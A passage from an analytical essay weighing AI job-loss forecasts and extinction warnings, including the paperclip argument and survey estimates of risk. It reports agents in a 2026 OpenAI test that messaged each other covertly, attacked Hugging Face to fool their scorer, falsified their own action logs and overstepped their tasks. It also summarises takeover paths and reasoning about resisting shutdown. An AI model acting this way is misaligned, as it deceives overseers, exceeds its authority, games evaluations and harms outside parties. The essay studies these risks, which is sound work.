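Briggs has found another reason not to rely on reassuring figures, which is that employers tend to automate when business is bad. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk or machine operator, stayed steady while the economy grew, but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterwards. Briggs also found that in 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

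Employers could therefore already have software that does much of their junior staff's work, yet keep the staff until the next recession. But believers in the forecast shouldn't use this argument to excuse every year without mass job losses, and they should change their minds if exposed occupations suffer no more than others in a serious recession.

### Who gains from the forecast

Affleck argued on Rogan's podcast that companies predict the end of work to justify their valuations. They do have that motive. Lichtenberg reports that global spending on AI equipment and buildings will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, and investors need a reason to think they will get it back. Savings on wages could provide one. If AI replaced 3.2 million junior workers who each cost $80,000 a year, employers would save $256 billion a year, and AI companies could charge them much of that. A forecast of mass job loss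 is therefore also a forecast of AI companies' sales. Amodei gave his forecast to Axios after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's latest models.

But other companies with the same motive have made different predictions. Sam Altman's OpenAI also has a valuation to justify, and Axios presented him as the optimist. In a 2024 essay, Altman wrote that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. Axios also reported that other leading AI executives shared Amodei's fear in private, where expressing it would do little to influence the public. AI company employees, many of whom own shares, gave much the same moderate forecast as everyone else in the survey, and McCrory publicly contradicted his own chief executive.

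Self-interest is no reason to distrust Anthropic's warnings more than its reassurances if it explains both. Warnings may impress investors, and reassurances may calm politicians.

People who don't sell AI have made similar predictions. Farley runs a car company, although he might please his shareholders by promising a smaller office payroll. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, told Axios that AI would "eviscerate" entry-level office jobs for people under 30. He expected the issue to matter in the 2028 presidential campaign, so he may have had a political motive. The surveyed economists had less to gain, and they gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their answers lend some support to the idea that AI could take many jobs, but not to Amodei's timetable.

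The forecast has probably hurt Amodei somewhat, though not much financially. Critics said he was hyping his product, but it is hard to identify a customer or investor that Anthropic lost because of the warning. He also suggested a "token tax", under which the government would receive perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said. He was right, but the tax would cost him money only if Congress passed it.

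Affleck is right that some people who predict mass job loss would profit if others believed them, but he hasn't shown that profit is why they predict it. The payroll records and unemployment claims don't depend on anyone's motives, so they are better evidence about the forecast than what Amodei or Affleck says.

### Figures that would test it

Amodei's forecast is precise enough to fail. The table gives some reasonable thresholds, though others might set them a little higher or lower.

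| Measure | Latest figure | Would support the forecast | Would count against it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | 4.0% (November 2026) | 10% or more, with exposed occupations hit hardest | Below 6%, with participation steady | May 2030 |
| Jobs held by workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups | 11% below November 2022 | About 50% below | Less than 25% below | May 2030 |
| White-collar jobs, as Burning Glass counts them | 31.9 million | Below 29 million | 32 million or more | May 2030 |

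High unemployment alone wouldn't show that AI is eliminating jobs, because US unemployment reached 10% in 2009 for other reasons. If AI is the cause, occupations exposed to it should lose many more jobs than others, and employment in them should stay low when the economy recovers.

For Amodei's warning to come true, job losses among young workers would have to speed up a great deal. Their employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 3% a year since November 2022. It would have to fall by about 14% a year from June 2026 to be down by half in May 2030. At the present pace it would be down by about 22% by then, which would be bad for graduates but less than half the drop Amodei warned about.

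Two predictions can be tested earlier, around the middle of 2027. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that companies would move from using AI to help staff to using it to do their jobs in "as little as a couple of years or less", so signs of that shift should be plain by then. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," McCrory wrote in July 2026, "at least not because of AI". Unemployment was 4.2% in the latest figures he had. If it is above 5.5% in July 2027 without a recession, and workers in jobs exposed to AI account for most of the rise, McCrory will have been wrong and Amodei's forecast will look much more likely.

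## Are warnings of human extinction propaganda?

Researchers can use payroll records to check whether AI is taking jobs from young people, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the risk that AI will kill everyone. People who warn of extinction have to rely on an argument about how a very capable system would behave and on evidence from existing systems. Affleck alluded to the best-known version of that argument when he said "we're paperclips".

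### The paperclip argument

Bostrom's silly goal makes it plain that an AI wouldn't have to hate people to be dangerous. The argument has five steps:

1. Someone builds an AI that is much better than people at making plans and carrying them out.
2. The AI's goal leaves out human welfare.
3. More resources would help the AI achieve its goal, and so would staying switched on.
4. People need many of the same resources and might switch the AI off, so it has a reason to take control away from them.
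5. It succeeds, and people die or lose control of their future for good.

The second step can happen without a malicious programmer. Developers mostly reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing goals into modern AI systems, and a system can learn to get the score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt could learn to face the wall instead of cleaning the floor.

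The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the third step in 2008. Researchers now call it "instrumental convergence", because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Someone who wants to become a surgeon and someone who wants to sail around the world would both benefit from money and good health. A paperclip-making AI wouldn't need to fear death to resist being switched off, because it couldn't make paperclips while it was off. It would have the same reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

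The conclusion needs all five steps, so people can agree on what the steps are and still disagree enormously about the danger. If each step is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 59%. At 50% for each step, it is about 3%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists estimates of more than 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and less than 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Five equal steps would produce Yudkowsky's figure if each were about 99% likely, and LeCun's if each were less than about 16% likely. They probably didn't reach their numbers this way, and AI could also cause a catastrophe by other routes, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

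### Where critics break the chain

Some critics reject the first step because they think AI is nowhere near that capable. That was easier to defend a few years ago, and Affleck's claim in January that progress was levelling off has held up poorly. Still, developers have no automatic way to score a model's attempts at taking over a country, which makes the task more like writing a good scene than proving a theorem.

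Amodei, though better known for his warnings, doubts the simplest form of the second step. In a January 2026 essay, he called it a "hidden assumption" that an AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and he thinks they pick up something more like a jumble of human habits. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of that essay, replied that the supposed assumption is "a carefully argued conclusion", and that a system with complicated aims can still behave like a ruthless sociopath.

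The reader is right that having many aims doesn't make anyone safe, since a mob boss may love opera and his grandchildren and still have people killed. But a jumble of human habits could include a real reluctance to kill people, and the argument holds only if that reluctance is missing or too weak to matter. Nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to be sure either way.

The third step is most convincing for goals without a limit. An AI that has to make ten paperclips by Friday needs few resources. Defenders of the argument reply that it might still seize more computers to check its count, but this seems weak because a tiny gain in certainty would rarely be worth a fight with humanity. Developers may also be able to train systems to accept being switched off, although it's hard to know whether that training would hold in new situations.

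Other critics accept that an AI might seek control but doubt that it could get it. They point out that people run the power stations and the armies, and could use other AIs to monitor it. The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, and that people would meanwhile hand it more and more of their work. This is possible but difficult to test, because a harmless AI and one waiting to take control would behave the same way for a long time. Good behaviour today is therefore only weak evidence that an AI is safe, and it is not evidence that the AI is plotting.

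### Affleck, Marx and the people who mean it

Affleck's position is stronger than his half-sentence at Screentime suggested. Most AI that people use takes an input, produces an output and stops. If AI keeps working this way, the harm will come from people using it badly, as he fears some students already do.

Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, reached a similar conclusion. *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026), published five days before Affleck spoke, dismisses the extinction scenarios as science fiction that benefits the companies. Marx argues that the scenarios make the companies' products look more capable than they are and distract regulators from the harm those products already do.

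Marx's main example is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent scenarios but decided not to alert the authorities. According to reporting that Marx cites, the shooter then used a second account to plan the attack. Dozens of lawsuits followed, and OpenAI denies blame.

Other critics made the same argument that month. The summary of Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) describes the threat of an AI apocalypse as hype that misdirects both opposition and regulation. Creative Good's *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (2026) attributes the hype to a "desperate need to keep the AI bubble inflated", and its writer finds it laughable that companies expect AI both to cure cancer and to kill everyone. The two expectations are compatible, though, because a system that could design a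 medicine could probably also design a poison.

Affleck and Marx would both call extinction warnings propaganda, but they disagree about AI itself. Affleck thinks it is a useful tool that people will stop fearing once they use it. Marx thinks it is hurting people now and that they should be angrier about it. Someone persuaded by Marx would want the government to step in.

Marx's account of the scenario is also slightly inaccurate. He writes of chatbots that "gain sentience and go after their creators", but the paperclip argument doesn't require an AI to be sentient or to hold a grudge. A resemblance to *The Terminator* doesn't count against the argument either, since writers also imagined submarines and Moon landings before they were real.

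His claim about distraction is easier to check. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about it without making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is good evidence against the claim that the warnings distract ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have time for only so many bills, and newspapers, which have limited space on the front page.

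People who give these warnings mostly mean them literally. Hundreds of them, including prominent scientists and executives, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build such systems, collects several of their estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, estimated a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Amodei estimates a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people would survive.

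When Affleck imitates the warning as "It's going to kill us all", he presents a risk as a prediction. Yudkowsky comes close to predicting extinction, but Bengio and Amodei both think people will probably avoid catastrophe.

### Who gains from the warnings

Like the job-loss forecasts, extinction warnings may impress investors, because a company that says its product could threaten civilization is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful.

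Another charge is that the companies want rules that would protect them from competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring AI companies to assess the risks of their most advanced models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself instead of the public, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

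This can happen without anyone lying about the danger. Suppose the new rules cost every company $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but a rival with $200 million would lose a quarter of its revenue and might give up. The argument is weaker for rules that apply only to the most advanced models, because a company that can afford to train one can probably afford to comply.

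Amodei also wants a speed limit, which could help the leading companies more. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. If every American company had to wait, whichever was ahead would find it easier to stay ahead. But Chinese companies wouldn't have to obey an American law, and Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. A company that cared only about its lead would therefore have reasons both to support and to oppose his plan.

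A good rule can also benefit established companies. Drug trials keep dangerous drugs off the market, but their cost helps large drug makers by keeping out small competitors. Sacks's charge is a reason for Congress to read the bill carefully.

In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei mentions accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

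The idea's age is evidence against the theory that AI companies invented it to sell their products. The paperclip example dates from 2003 and Omohundro's work from 2008, while OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. People believed the idea before either company existed, though a company can still use an old idea as advertising.

Academics with no AI model to sell share the concern. They may enjoy the attention or want grants for safety research, but Bengio, whom *An International Agreement* calls the most cited living scientist, didn't need to warn of extinction to get noticed. The worry is easy to find outside the companies, so their self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

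The companies' own employees have also raised concerns, and 1,386 of them have signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, and a slowdown could make those shares worth less.

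The letter doesn't mention extinction, and its signers ask for the tools to slow AI development, not for a slowdown now. Most employees risked little by signing it. The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI worry about losing control of it, but it doesn't show how many of them expect that to end in extinction.

### Do the companies act as if they believe it?

A company that really thought its product might end civilization could stop making it. None of the leading companies has stopped, which is probably the best reason to doubt their sincerity.

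Amodei answers that the danger depends on how people build AI. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that a careful company can push its rivals to be careful too, and that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. His reasoning is coherent, and it also allows him to keep running a very valuable company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

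Amodei's actions are another kind of evidence. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Lotz (2026) reported the decision for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and its protection against theft. He adds that no incident prompted the delay and calls six weeks "very substantial", because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

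It does much less to delay the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect, and Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's researchers keep working. When training starts in January, they can use what they have learned since November, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

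Lifland and his colleagues want AI research to pause as soon as possible, so they had little reason to flatter Anthropic. They say their model probably underestimates the delay slightly. Even if the true delay were twice their estimate, waiting about six weeks would produce less than one week of delay.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones, which could matter more. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Both effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model,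 which is only slightly worse.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the new offer to slowing down to 85, when the driver ought to stop. His and Lifland's warnings are hard to explain as marketing, because both take the danger more seriously than Anthropic does and want the company to stop building what it sells.

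Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly since the shares had fallen the week before. Still, the delay would be a more convincing sign of Anthropic's sincerity if it had hurt the share price. The company may be giving up more in other ways. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that it is also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

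Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, because few customers would pay for deceptive software. The decision is therefore good evidence that unreliable behaviour is a real problem, but only weak evidence that OpenAI's managers fear extinction.

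### "Another form of computing"

Affleck's phrase is literally true, since an AI model is a program that runs on chips. But the paperclip argument depends on whether AI does roughly what its users tell it to do, as earlier software does. Editing tools do, but AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by operating a computer themselves, sometimes do things their users didn't ask for.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. It also reports that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts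 AI models and data.

The agents had already found a way to generate answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied managed to do so in small tests.

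This looks quite different from the software Affleck sells. The agents treated access, allies and concealment as means to complete their task. That is a real example of the third step in the paperclip argument, involving current models on a company's own computers. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though their reasoning acknowledged that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The incident fits the argument less well in another respect. Some agents risked failing their own task to collect information for the others, and many were generally inclined to help their "peers". An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would do this only if it led to more paperclips. Their behavior looks more like Amodei's jumble of habits, although those habits evidently didn't prevent the attack.

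The agents were far from causing human extinction. They were trying to get a passing grade, and METR found no sign that they were trying to fool people as well as the scorer. They never found a general way to cheat the scorer. Their activity dropped when many of their runs ended, and Hugging Face then cut off their access. The test had also asked them to break into software, which made hacking more likely than usual. METR didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse it.

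METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concludes that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it hard to remove, though that limit would probably change in the following months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

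One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, found the July incident much more alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra writes that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier. Cotra describes how agents might go the rest of the way by keeping a hidden group running inside an AI company, recruiting newer models into it and weakening the systems meant to detect it. The company would hand them more of its work until they effectively controlled the company, and by then governments and armies might depend on them too.

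Cotra thought agents would probably be able to do the first part within six months. But "50% of the way" describes a distance, not a 50% chance. The second half could also be much harder than the first, as it is on Everest, where Base Camp is already more than halfway up by height.

One reader suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description and that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task. That may well be right, but it isn't reassuring, because the paperclip machine is also trying very hard to complete its task. The incident differs from the paperclip scenario because the agents didn't have the capability described in its first step and didn't win, as the machine does in the last step.

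### What AI researchers think

The best-known estimates of the danger come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the survey's main question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 researchers who got this version of the question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

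The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The question also covers more than Affleck's "kill us all", since people who survived but could never again decide their own future would count as disempowered. The chance of extinction alone should therefore be lower than the combined figure for extinction and disempowerment.

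Respondents also seem to have been unsure of their numbers. Another version of the question asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The 5% figure is better read as a sign that many researchers take the possibility seriously than as a measurement of the risk.

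A third question described a future in which AI outperforms people at every task. *An International Agreement* reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The paper treats this as part of "a broad consensus" that the threat is significant, which overstates the agreement because the other 62% gave a lower chance.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports an objection that asking about extinction in this way encourages extreme answers. Critics also told the magazine that such speculation distracts from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. The first objection has some force, because someone who has never thought about a question may answer 5% just to avoid answering zero.

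An open question avoids that problem but can miss concerns that people hold and don't mention. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports on a University College London survey that let researchers name their own concerns, and only 3% named an apocalypse. The site is minor, so the figure deserves some caution. It could be accurate without contradicting the 2023 survey, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still mention misinformation first.

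All these researchers gave their views some time ago, and the field moves quickly. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* describes the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. It reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, when asked the same question, gave a median answer of 10%. The models learned from what people have written about AI, including much about this question, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the human estimates.

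Audiences can be far more pessimistic than researchers. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was in the 40–60% range. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion and even weaker evidence of the danger itself.

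AI experts may not know the argument either. Intelligibberish reports that only 21% of the experts in one survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the third step of the paperclip argument, and that those who knew the most about safety theory tended to worry the most. They may worry because they understand the argument, or they may have studied it because they were already worried. But many of the experts who aren't worried can't have rejected instrumental convergence, at least under that name, because they had never heard of it.
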